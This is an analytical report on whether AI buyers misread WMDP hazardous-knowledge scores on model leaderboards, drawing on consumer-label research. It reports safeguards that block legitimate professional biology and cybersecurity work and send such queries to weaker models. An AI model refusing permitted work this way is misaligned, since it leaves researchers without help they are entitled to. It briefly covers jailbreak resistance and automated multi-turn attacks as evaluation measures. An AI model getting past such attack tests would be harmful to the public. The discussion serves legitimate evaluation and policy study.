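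A label can fail even when people have read it, perhaps partly because they forget some of what they saw at the top of a table while they work through the rows. Damman, Hendriks and colleagues (2009), in *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?*, asked 20 Dutch people to think aloud as they looked at web pages comparing hospitals and health insurance. Many felt overwhelmed straight away. One complained of having to move back and forth after forgetting what was at the top. The headings also didn't stay in place when people scrolled down. The interviews didn't test scale direction, but a "lower is better" note at the top of a long list would scroll out of sight in the same way.

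An explanation on another page is likely to help even less. Hibbard and Sofaer say it is a mistake to assume that people will click through to find out what a measure means. If the label isn't clear, people tend to ignore the measure or treat it as unimportant. That is less harmful than reading it backwards, but it still leaves them without the information.

Readers can also misunderstand what a number measures, which is a different mistake from forgetting a label. Hibbard and Sofaer give two examples from hospital reports in which readers mistake a sign of poor care for a sign of access to care. A long average stay can mean that patients had complications or recovered slowly, but many readers think it means the hospital lets people stay as long as they need. A high readmission rate is supposed to show that patients went home too early or fell ill again, but readers may think it means the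 hospital will take them back whenever necessary. Hibbard and Sofaer don't say how often readers make these mistakes.

These readers are like the people who admired nursing homes with many pressure sores. Their reasoning is coherent, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake. A reminder that lower is better might confuse them at first because it would contradict what they think the number means, so they would also need to know what the measure is for.

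People can read a price in two ways. Everyone would like to pay less for the same thing, but Hibbard and Sofaer report that American consumers typically believe more expensive products are better, and are likely to use price as a stand-in for quality when they have no other information. So people can know that a lower number is better for them and still take a high one as a recommendation.

### Would AI customers make the same mistakes?

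Most people who compare models on Foundry are developers or other technical staff, who should be better with numbers than the general public. In a 2003 survey of more than 19,000 American adults, described by Peters and colleagues, 55% had no more than basic skills with numbers. Technical customers also regularly use metrics where lower is better, such as latency (the delay before a system responds), error rates and cost. If the main problem were a lack of practice with such scales, engineers ought to make fewer mistakes than people choosing a nursing home.

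A study of medical professionals gives some idea of how far expertise helps. Govindan, Chopra and Iwashyna (2017), in *Do Clinicians Understand Quality Metric Data?*, tested 97 clinicians, mostly doctors and nurses, on a table of invented data about bloodstream infections in hospitals. The table stayed on the screen above every question, so nobody had to remember it. One of the measures was a ratio:

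standardised infection ratio = actual infections / expected infections

The expected number of infections accounts for the kinds of patients a hospital treats. A hospital with six infections where ten were expected has a ratio of 0.6, and one with three where two were expected has a ratio of 1.5. The second hospital had fewer infections but did worse given the patients it treated.

Almost all the clinicians (95%) correctly said whether a higher or lower ratio was better, and 80% could find the hospital with the lowest infection rate. But only 51% could say which hospital was most effective at preventing infections. Members of hospital quality committees did no better on the test overall than the other clinicians. The clinicians were volunteers who followed two researchers on Twitter, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

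Nearly everyone knew whether a high or low ratio was better, so the other 49% should not be counted as direction errors. They probably had trouble working out which column answered the question, since the hospital with the lowest infection rate need not be the best at prevention. AI customers have the same difficulty. A developer might know that lower is better for both WMDP and the attack success rate, but not know which to use when choosing a model for a public chatbot.

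Some inverted metrics are hard even for experts to read. Doctors use the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must take a treatment for one of them to benefit, so a treatment with a number of 10 is much more effective than one with 50. Peters and colleagues advise against using the figure with the public, and say it arguably shouldn't be used with doctors either.

Engineers' experience may also fail to protect them because the inverted metrics they know best have names that show which direction is better. Nobody wants more errors, longer delays or higher costs, and "attack success rate" at least suggests an attack. The nursing-home measures had similarly clear names, such as "percentage of residents with pressure sores", which states the harm. People still misread them, but a careful reader who had forgotten the label could work out the direction from the name.

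A customer looking at WMDP gets less help. Microsoft reports the score as "accuracy", which means success in nearly every other test of an AI model. The leaderboard's title uses "knowledge", which is also usually good in a model. The full name, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, would make most people pause, but the abbreviation hides it. An engineer's training could even be a disadvantage here, because someone who has compared accuracy scores for years is used to picking the highest one.

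Business customers have some protections that the people in these studies lacked. They can take days to decide, try the models and ask a colleague who knows what WMDP is. But they may get no feedback if they misread the score. A developer who chose a high-latency model by mistake would notice the slow responses right away. A model with a lot of hazardous knowledge could work well in a customer-service tool for years, and nobody would find out that the buyer had thought a higher score was better.

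The nursing-home study's error rate of one in ten is therefore hard to apply to AI customers. The rate is probably lower among people who know what WMDP tests, since they would have to forget something they already understand, but it could easily be higher among people who have never heard of WMDP, because they may not know that a lower score is better.

Suppose two models have the same quality index and price, but Larch has a WMDP accuracy of 0.88 and Alder has 0.52. A security specialist would probably see at once that Larch has more hazardous knowledge. A developer who read about WMDP last week might still choose Larch after an hour of looking for the highest number in every other column. Someone who sees only the words "accuracy" and "knowledge" might reasonably choose Larch because it appears to have more knowledge.

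## Does a high hazard score make a model look more capable?

Models that know more about dangerous biology also tend to know more about most other subjects, so a high hazardous-knowledge score usually belongs to a capable model. A developer who picks Larch over Alder because its WMDP score makes it seem more knowledgeable has misread the column, but has made a sensible guess about Larch. It is less clear how many customers will read the score this way. In some experiments a warning made a product more attractive, while in others people who thought something was risky also thought it was less beneficial.

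### How closely the score follows general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the connection in *Safetywashing* while studying which safety tests make it easy for developers to present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They worried about this practice, which they call safetywashing. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which helped build WMDP.

The researchers took 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's value on that combination was its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the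 capabilities ranking.

Their measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, uses only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and no models tie, then:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A result of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues rescored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, more correct answers therefore gave a lower score, so the correlations with capability came out negative. Customers on Foundry see plain accuracy, for which the same correlations are positive.

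| WMDP subject | Rescored WMDP and capabilities score | Plain accuracy and capabilities score | Plain accuracy and training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The last column uses estimates of the computation used to train each model, which Ren and colleagues had for 21 of the 26. Someone who knew only those estimates could have predicted the WMDP ranking fairly well.

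These correlations are about as high as those of an ordinary ability test. The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve ability tests. That percentage is the average of the squared correlations between each test and the capabilities score, so a typical test had a correlation of about:

√0.708 ≈ 0.84

The average for the three WMDP subjects is 0.85. The comparison is rough, because the WMDP figures are rank correlations and the twelve tests helped define the score they are compared with. Even so, WMDP's correlations alone would not distinguish it from the twelve tests.

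However, the models are old and vary widely, from Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model of its day, to a version of Qwen 1.5 with only half a billion parameters. Such a mixture can easily produce a high correlation, since very small models do badly at everything. A customer choosing among five good models would probably find a weaker correlation.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry. The questions came from science tests and a Chinese college entrance exam instead of WMDP, and only 304 dealt with something specifically hazardous. When Jin and colleagues ranked the models on those 304 alone, the order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93). A model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry was therefore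 a good guide to its knowledge of hazardous chemistry. The result provides little evidence about biology, because 265 of the 304 questions were on chemistry. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also overtook GPT-5.5 for first place on the hazardous questions, but the margin was small enough to be chance.

Models that do well on one test of general ability still tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation across a set of tests given to leading models. That share isn't strictly comparable with the 70.8% in Ren and colleagues' study, which used other tests and models, but it gives no sign that general ability has split into many unrelated skills.

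Saturation may have weakened the correlation between WMDP scores and general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that every leading model it covered scored well above the human expert baseline of 43.3% on the chemistry questions, and that scores had saturated across model families and sizes. Later that year, Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* also found little variation between models in chemistry. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, concluded that many biology test tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent progress shows up mainly on the difficult ones. So the newest models could outperform older ones on hard biology tasks while scoring barely higher on WMDP.

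### When the column adds information

Suppose a marketplace lists three models:

| Model | Quality index | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Rowan | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Willow | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The two columns rank the three models in the same order (a rank correlation of 1). A customer who mistakes a high WMDP score for praise will therefore choose Birch, the same model they would choose on quality alone. If they instead correctly read the score as a warning and give it priority, they will choose Willow, the weakest of the three. Willow may well be the least dangerous, but mostly because it performs poorly in general.

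Now add a fourth model, Cedar, with a quality index of 0.78 and a WMDP accuracy of 0.40. Cedar is second of four on quality and last on WMDP, and its arrival moves Rowan and Willow down a place on quality. The differences in rank are 0 for Birch, 1 for Rowan, 1 for Willow and 2 for Cedar, so the correlation falls sharply:

1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

Cedar is unusual because its WMDP score is so low for a model of its quality. A straight line fitted to the first three models gives the score one would expect:

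expected WMDP = 0.663 + 1.3 × (quality − 0.65)

For Cedar's quality index of 0.78, the formula gives a hazard score of 0.83, but Cedar scored 0.43 less than that. A customer building a public chatbot could choose Cedar over Birch and get a model with far less hazardous knowledge and a quality index only 0.02 lower. Reading the hazard score as a measure of capability does the most harm in cases like this, where the score is most useful. A customer who thinks a high score is good will reject Cedar, perhaps suspecting that a model with such poor "accuracy" can't deserve its quality index.

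A real model could end up like Cedar because its developer left hazardous texts out of the training data or trained it mainly for something else. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for four open models, including two for programming, Code World Model (CWM) and Qwen3-Coder.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |
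| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |

Both programming models scored lower than the two general ones, especially in chemistry. Weakness in chemistry matters little to a company that needs a programming assistant, so the score could help it choose. But the margins of error are too wide to separate Llama 4 Maverick from gpt-oss-120b in biology, or the two programming models from each other in chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares CWM with open models of similar ability. This is the right comparison, because almost any model looks safe beside a much more capable one.

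Ren and colleagues considered WMDP a good research test because rescored results tend to get worse as general ability rises. A developer can't improve its rescored result just by building a bigger model, so the test is hard to use for safetywashing. The same property is awkward for customers, because a list with the safest scores first will have many of the weakest models at the top.

Customers learn more from scores for resistance to attack, because those are harder to predict from a model's general ability. In Ren and colleagues' data, three measures of how often models withstood jailbreaks correlated with general ability at only −0.28 to −0.43, so the more capable models tended to resist slightly less well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found no good evidence of a common factor behind the scores, so a customer can't assume that a model that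 does well on one such test will do well on the rest.

Jin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same measured knowledge of biology and chemistry, but when an automated attacker pressed them over several rounds, Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Some of the gap came from the service around the model. About two thirds of Claude Opus 4's turns came back empty, probably because a filter had removed the reply, and Jin and colleagues counted those turns as safe. In the scenarios where at least one reply got through, Claude Opus 4 scored 72.8.

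### Two websites that misread WMDP

The benchmark site LLM Stats shows how easily a hazard score can be presented as a measure of capability. Grok-4.1 Thinking "leads" its WMDP ranking, which includes no other model. The page correctly describes WMDP as a test of a model's capacity to help malicious people make weapons, but it also charts "progress over time" with a line for the "state-of-the-art frontier" and lists healthcare among the test's categories. The layout looks like a standard template for benchmarks, most of which reward high scores. If so, someone could have added WMDP to the database without changing the wording, even if nobody believed that knowledge of weapons is an achievement.

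LayerLens, a company that evaluates AI models, ran WMDP on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, and both scored over 70%. Its *Benchmark Spotlight* correctly warned readers that higher accuracy isn't necessarily better. But it mistakenly took the scores to mean that the models lacked proper guardrails, since they had answered every question instead of refusing.

But WMDP's builders removed the questions that were too sensitive to publish, so even a well-guarded model is unlikely to refuse the ones that remain. LayerLens's claim that the scores suggested neither model had undergone much unlearning is better supported. LayerLens also wrongly lists nuclear weapons among the test's subjects and omits chemical weapons, although WMDP has a chemistry section.

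A reader who trusted LLM Stats might choose Larch for its score of 0.88. One who trusted LayerLens might reject Larch as unguarded, even though its safeguards stop all but 0.3% of harmful requests. We can't tell from two web pages how common either mistake is, but both companies work with benchmarks professionally, and most of their readers will know less about WMDP than they do.

Researchers who publish WMDP scores for other researchers have simple ways to avoid the first mistake. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has an upward arrow beside accuracy and a note that the arrow means higher risk. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) includes WMDP's biology questions among six safety tests and counts correct answers to them as unsafe behaviour.

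### When a warning attracts people

Some customers may understand that the score is a warning and still be drawn to the model. The closest evidence comes from products such as alcohol, cigarettes and video games, and the reasons for the attraction differ by product.

Australian drinks carry a label showing how many "standard drinks" they contain, each with 10 grams of alcohol, to help people keep track of how much they drink. Jones and Gregory (2009), in *The impact of more visible standard drink labelling on youth alcohol consumption*, held six focus groups with university students. Most of the students said they noticed the labels and considered them when buying, but mainly to find the strongest drinks for the lowest cost. If a $16 bottle contains eight standard drinks, for example, a student can work out from the label that each one costs $2. The students understood the labels but used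 them to seek out alcohol rather than to limit their drinking.

Focus groups are good for discovering that people use a label this way, but not for measuring how often. In *Informing drinkers*, Blackwell, Drax and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 1,884 British drinkers. They showed each person one of four kinds of label, then asked which of three unfamiliar beers, with 4%, 5% or 6% alcohol, they would choose to drink. None of the labels made people more likely to pick a stronger beer.

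That result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the students were wrong. All four labels gave the percentage of alcohol, so everyone in the experiment could see which beer was strongest. Blackwell and colleagues compared ways of presenting strength and didn't include a group who saw no strength information. They also asked people to make an imaginary choice with no prices, which left out the bargain-hunting that the students described.

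Other research on alcohol is mixed. *No Impact of Calorie or Unit Information on Ad Libitum Alcohol Consumption* found no effect from this information on how much people drank when they could have as much as they liked. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of 14 reports on young adults, found one study in which people used standard-drink information to drink more and another that linked it with drinking less. The review also found some evidence that health warnings can backfire, with some young adults rating the benefits of alcohol more highly after seeing them. By contrast, *Health warning labels on alcohol products* (Jones and Gregory, 2010) cites a 2006 review in which no study had reported harmful effects from warning labels, though that review didn't find that the warnings had much effect on drinking.

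Few AI customers want a model that can help make a weapon, but some have good reasons to want the knowledge that WMDP tests. A security company that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks needs a model with knowledge of attacks, and a vaccine laboratory needs one with knowledge of viruses. These customers are right to see a high score in the relevant subject as a useful capability. But a marketplace can't tell from a click whether a buyer sorting the column from high to low is a security company, a confused developer or an attacker.

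Age ratings seem to attract people for another reason, a resistance to rules that psychologists call reactance. Elly Konijn and colleagues at VU University Amsterdam tested 310 Dutch children and adolescents, who found video games more attractive the stricter the age label was. According to Fox News' *Study kids drawn to restricted video games*, this was true even of seven- and eight-year-olds, and young people who tend to resist rules were especially drawn to games labelled as violent. The pattern may depend on age. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) describes a 2003 overview by Bushman and Cantor in which warnings made films, programmes and games more attractive to people aged 8 to 17, but could put younger children off.

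This is weak evidence about professional buyers. A WMDP score doesn't restrict who can use a model, and an engineer who has to justify a purchase to a manager has less to gain from defying a warning than a twelve-year-old does. Reactance is more plausible when a vendor restricts access. A model available only to approved organisations might seem desirable partly because others can't have it.

A third possibility is that a warning makes the seller look honest. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed people in Israel advertisements with or without a warning about side effects. Three of their four studies compared people who faced a delay with people who did not. For cigarettes, the delay was a three-month wait for delivery. For the sweetener and the hair-loss medicine, people chose or gave their rating two weeks after seeing the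 advertisement.

| Product and measure | No delay, no warning | No delay, warning | Delay, no warning | Delay, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Artificial sweetener, packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss medicine, attractiveness out of 7 | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

The warnings worked as intended when there was no delay, but with a delay, people who had seen a warning ordered more, or rated the medicine more highly, than people who hadn't. Steinhart and colleagues' explanation is that, with a delay, people focus less on details such as side effects but keep the general impression that the seller was open about them. After two weeks, people rated the hair-loss advertisement as more trustworthy if it had included the warning (4.88 out of 7 against 3.35). In a follow-up with 100 women, general recollections, such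 as having seen a warning, made up about a fifth of all recollections when the women answered within minutes and almost two thirds when they answered some days later.

Steinhart and colleagues' results don't support the idea that unpleasant side effects make a medicine seem stronger, which would be the closest parallel to a high hazard score making a model seem more capable. The increase in appeal they found was tied to trust in the advertisement, and they didn't measure how powerful people thought the products were.

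The results are also uncertain. The studies had between 34 and 76 participants, so each average in the table comes from only about twenty people. Orders for cigarettes after the delay varied so much that a few people ordering many packs could account for much of the difference. Several of the comparisons barely reached statistical significance, and one narrowly missed it. The effect is worth testing with AI customers, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to design a marketplace around.

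If the effect is real, it could apply to companies that compare models one month and sign a contract the next. A buyer might forget that Larch scored 0.88 but remember that its vendor published the figure. That would help a vendor that announces the score itself. It would help much less if the marketplace measured the score and the vendor never mentioned it.

### When a warning puts people off

A well-known finding also points in the opposite direction. *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judge a technology or activity to be risky tend to judge it less beneficial, even though in practice risky things often have large benefits, since people would otherwise have little reason to put up with them. The paper explains the inverse relationship by a general feeling for or against the technology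 or activity, which influences both judgements.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. When people had to judge quickly, and so had less chance to consider risks and benefits separately, they had a stronger tendency to rate riskier things as less beneficial. In another experiment, the researchers told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, and many changed their view of the other as well. For example, telling them that the risk was high tended to make the benefits seem smaller.

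If this holds for AI models, a customer who learns that Larch knows a lot about weapons may start to feel that Larch is a bad model in general, perhaps unreliable or likely to give offensive answers. WMDP measures none of those things. The feeling should have less influence on judgements the customer can check against a number in the table, such as Larch's quality index, than on judgements about what the table leaves out, such as how trustworthy the vendor is.

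Customers could plausibly read a high hazard score as a sign of capability or as a warning, and the wording of the column probably has a large effect on which they choose. They are more likely to see capability if the label sounds like praise, and danger if it mentions weapons. Customers in a hurry are more likely to go with their first impression.

What the customer already knows also matters. An engineer who has noticed that strong models score high on nearly every test has some reason to take a high WMDP score as a sign of expertise. That is a better reason than people had for admiring nursing homes with many pressure sores. A hospital compliance officer, who works on risk but rarely looks at benchmarks, is more likely to be put off by the score and may even reject a model with excellent safeguards.

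The evidence isn't good enough to say which group is larger. The alcohol and age-rating studies involved people who wanted the product partly for the quality that the label warned about, and most AI customers don't want help with weapons. The studies of risk and benefit asked people for opinions about whole technologies and didn't show them a table of prices and quality scores. Ordinary buyers who understand that the score is a warning seem more likely to be put off at first than attracted, as in Steinhart and colleagues' studies, where warnings cut orders when there was no delay. The research on warnings doesn't apply to buyers who don't realise that the score is one, and they still have the habit of looking for the highest number.

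### Do vendors use danger as advertising?

If a reputation for danger can make a model look powerful, vendors have a motive to encourage it. Suspicion that they do so dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The company said people might misuse it to produce deceptive text on a large scale, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment in responsible publication, released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

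The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 raises the same suspicion. Anthropic let a few organisations use the model for cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #28* quotes the company's explanation that models this capable need stronger cyber safeguards before general release. Anthropic added that it was making swift progress and expected to offer models of that class to all its customers within weeks.

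The public hears that the model is too powerful to sell, a few well-known organisations get it first, and everyone else hears that it is coming soon. A company might follow this schedule to promote the model or because it sincerely wants to finish its safeguards before selling it, so we can't tell its motive from the timing. GPT-2's eventual release doesn't prove that the original concern was fake, because OpenAI was uncertain about the risk in February and knew more by November.

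A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. It loses little by calling a model dangerous, but it loses business when it turns customers away or sells them a product that refuses legitimate work. Handing biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model must have annoyed some of the biologists who were paying for Fable. In Jin and colleagues' tests, three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns under attack. A company interested only in making its models look dangerous would have little reason to build filters that strict. These restrictions suggest that Anthropic means what it says about the risk, although they don't show that it has estimated the risk correctly, and a sincere warning can still be good publicity.

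A vendor doesn't choose the WMDP score that a marketplace shows, so the score is more credible than the vendor's own announcement and potentially more useful in an advertisement. Larch's vendor could quote the 0.88 as independent proof that its model is very capable. That shouldn't impress customers, since Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, both score about 86% on the biology questions.

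## How much would the score matter to a customer's choice?

A customer who understands a hazard score may still have little reason to act on it. If someone used a model to help make a weapon, the victims would probably be strangers to a company that bought the same model for its help desk. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people who took no part in the purchase. If the company chose a weaker model to avoid the hazard, however, the company itself would have to put up with the worse performance.

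Take Birch and Cedar, two of the invented models from the previous section. Birch has a quality index of 0.80 and a WMDP score of 0.84, while Cedar has 0.78 and 0.40. Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 customer questions a month, and the gap of 0.02 in quality means that Cedar fails to settle 200 questions that Birch would have settled. If staff then have to answer those at $6 each, choosing Cedar costs:

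200 × $6 = $1,200 a month

Real quality scores don't convert this exactly into unanswered questions, but the retailer would pay something and get nothing in return that it could record in its accounts. For Willow, whose quality index is only 0.50, the same calculation gives $18,000 a month.

A conscientious retailer might pay the $1,200, but doing so may do little to reduce the risk, because Birch is still on sale and anyone who wants its knowledge of weapons can go to another supplier. The choice matters more if the retailer opens a new way to reach the model, such as a public chatbot with no login and weaker filters than the vendor's. A tool that twelve accountants use to summarise invoices adds almost no risk, whichever model runs it.

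Compared with WMDP, the attack success rate measures a risk that falls much more on the buyer. If users get a shop's chatbot to write abuse or explain how to steal a car, screenshots of the conversation can damage the shop's reputation. Liu suggests using Foundry's chart of quality against safety to pick either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best model that meets a minimum standard of safety. Both methods rely on the attack success rate, and Liu offers no similar method for WMDP. Cassie Kozyrkov, a former chief decision scientist at Google whom PYMNTS quotes on Microsoft's plan, said that the real challenge was understanding trade-offs such as "Lower cost at what risk?", and for WMDP a buyer also has to consider who bears that risk.

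People sometimes put a public benefit ahead of a private one. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes a study by Irwin and colleagues in which people said how much they would pay for better air in Denver and for a better video recorder. Those who considered the two together offered more for the air, but when people considered them separately, they offered more for the recorder. Hsee suggests that a better video recorder is harder to justify when cleaner air is the alternative. A leaderboard that showed weapons knowledge beside price might have a similar effect on some buyers. But the people in the study were only saying what they would pay, and they did not have to justify the spending to a manager, as some buyers would.

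### Which customers would care?

A product team usually has a deadline and a budget, and people will judge it on whether the product works, so it has good reason to look at quality, price, speed and the attack success rate. A team might use the WMDP score to choose between two otherwise equal models, but it probably wouldn't give up much for a better score.

A compliance officer gets little credit for a clever product but may have to defend the choice of model if something goes wrong. If hazard scores are published, someone could later ask why the company bought the model with the most knowledge of weapons. The officer may therefore give the score more weight than its effect on actual harm justifies, or may just want a record that somebody considered it.

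A government department answers to the people an attack would hurt, so it has more reason than a retailer to pay for a model with a lower score. It may also rely more on published tests. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites a history of computer benchmarks which found that public bodies valued standard tests highly because they had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly. Private companies could settle for something cheaper and less rigorous. That history concerned hardware, but the rules that make officials justify a purchase also apply to software.

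Some public buyers want the dangerous knowledge for defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving government partners and vetted developers access to its biology models to prepare for biological threats. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations and added 150 more in June 2026, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

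### Customers who need the knowledge

A drug company or a security company may want a model that scores high in its own subject, but the score doesn't show how much of that knowledge the company can use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, although customers can still use them to review code and fix known problems. Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug-development questions on its Claude Fable models, so most researchers in those fields have to use its Opus models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

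Customers notice this kind of restriction quickly. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that when Claude Fable 5 came out, AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that it sent questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model. A buyer doing legitimate work will notice a blocked question the same day, but may never notice any effect from a high WMDP score.

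Vendors have responded by relaxing the safeguards for customers they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Attacking systems with permission, developing tools for doing so | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
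| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government identity document. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or credit for recently discovering a software flaw, and a small firm without either can offer certified staff and a sample of its work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' networks needs a further approval. Anthropic warns that even after approval, the filters may block some permitted work.

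Microsoft Foundry customers can apply for all three levels. Two companies could therefore choose the same Claude model from the same catalogue and get quite different amounts of help with an attack on a test network, even though the model's WMDP score would be the same for both. A security company would learn more from a column that showed which kinds of work the vendor blocks and who can have the blocks removed.

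OpenAI sells biologists a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for research in the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the June version was GPT-5.5 with further training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) adds that eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to get the model since September, with published prices from October. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the same month that academic laboratories can apply for sponsored access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers another vetted tier for organisations that only want to use the company's ordinary models in biology. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists its Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants.

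OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has one group of tests for beneficial abilities, such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, and another for dangerous ones, including "biorisk knowledge" and virology troubleshooting. A vaccine laboratory might reasonably see high scores in both groups as reasons to buy the model.

For a short time in 2026, the US government decided which customers could use some models at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic could release Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI called its restriction temporary and said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

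### How do organisations choose a model?

Microsoft's documentation puts safety second, after quality, among the things customers commonly consider. But a customer who checks only Foundry's main safety ranking won't see WMDP scores.

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks: eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research, beating the previous best score could be enough to call a model good. People in product and policy work generally wanted more evidence before an important decision, and some built their own tests or had people try the model.

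A bad score did more to rule a model out than a good score did to get it accepted. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. WMDP might therefore have some influence even on customers who wouldn't pay for a low score, since they might still rule out the most hazardous model. But they would need to choose a cutoff, and a score of 0.84 doesn't indicate where it should be. A customer who thinks that higher is better would mistakenly rule out Cedar instead.

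The interviewees didn't all agree on how much scores matter. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. Some interviewees were also talking about models they were building themselves. They could respond to a bad score by finding the bug, which a company that buys a finished model can't do.

The interviewees were particularly doubtful about public safety tests. A policy researcher said that a proxy could feasibly be used to compare models by risk, but that it was a lot harder to judge how risky any one model was, because people don't use models the way tests do. The same is true of WMDP. A research scientist in product work found public safety tests unsuitable because safety at his company meant following the company's own policy. A retailer's policy may well cover insults, privacy and bad medical advice without mentioning virology.

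Interviews with 19 people, several of whom the researchers found through other interviewees, can't establish how many buyers would give up some quality for less hazardous knowledge. A researcher could find out by offering buyers pairs of models that differ in quality, price and hazard, and recording which they choose.

### A number that is hard to judge

Some customers might care about weapons knowledge but give the score little weight because they can't tell whether 0.84 is high. Hsee uses the term "evaluability" for how easily people can tell how good or bad a value is without comparing it with another. When an attribute is hard to evaluate in this way, people judge mainly by the attributes they understand.

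One of Hsee's experiments used a measure for which lower is better. He asked 202 students how much they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs:

| | Distortion of the sound | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Changer A | 0.003% | 5 discs |
| Changer B | 0.01% | 20 discs |

Hsee told everyone that less distortion meant better sound. Even so, students who saw only changer B offered more than students who saw only changer A. They could roughly judge what holding 20 discs was worth, but they didn't know what 0.01% distortion sounds like.

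Other students also learned that most changers had between 0.002% distortion (best) and 0.012% (worst). A then got the higher offers, even though each student still saw only one changer. When Hsee asked how good an idea they had of what the distortion figure meant, the average answer was 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 4, up from 1.98 without the range but still well below the roughly 3.2 for capacity.

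The experiment suggests that a label saying "lower is better" isn't enough to make people use a number. But the students who saw both changers offered more for A whether or not they were given the range, because they could see that its distortion was lower. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues later reviewed other cases in which people's preferences reversed when they saw options together rather than alone. Foundry's leaderboards show models together, which should make a WMDP score easier to use than on a page about a single model.

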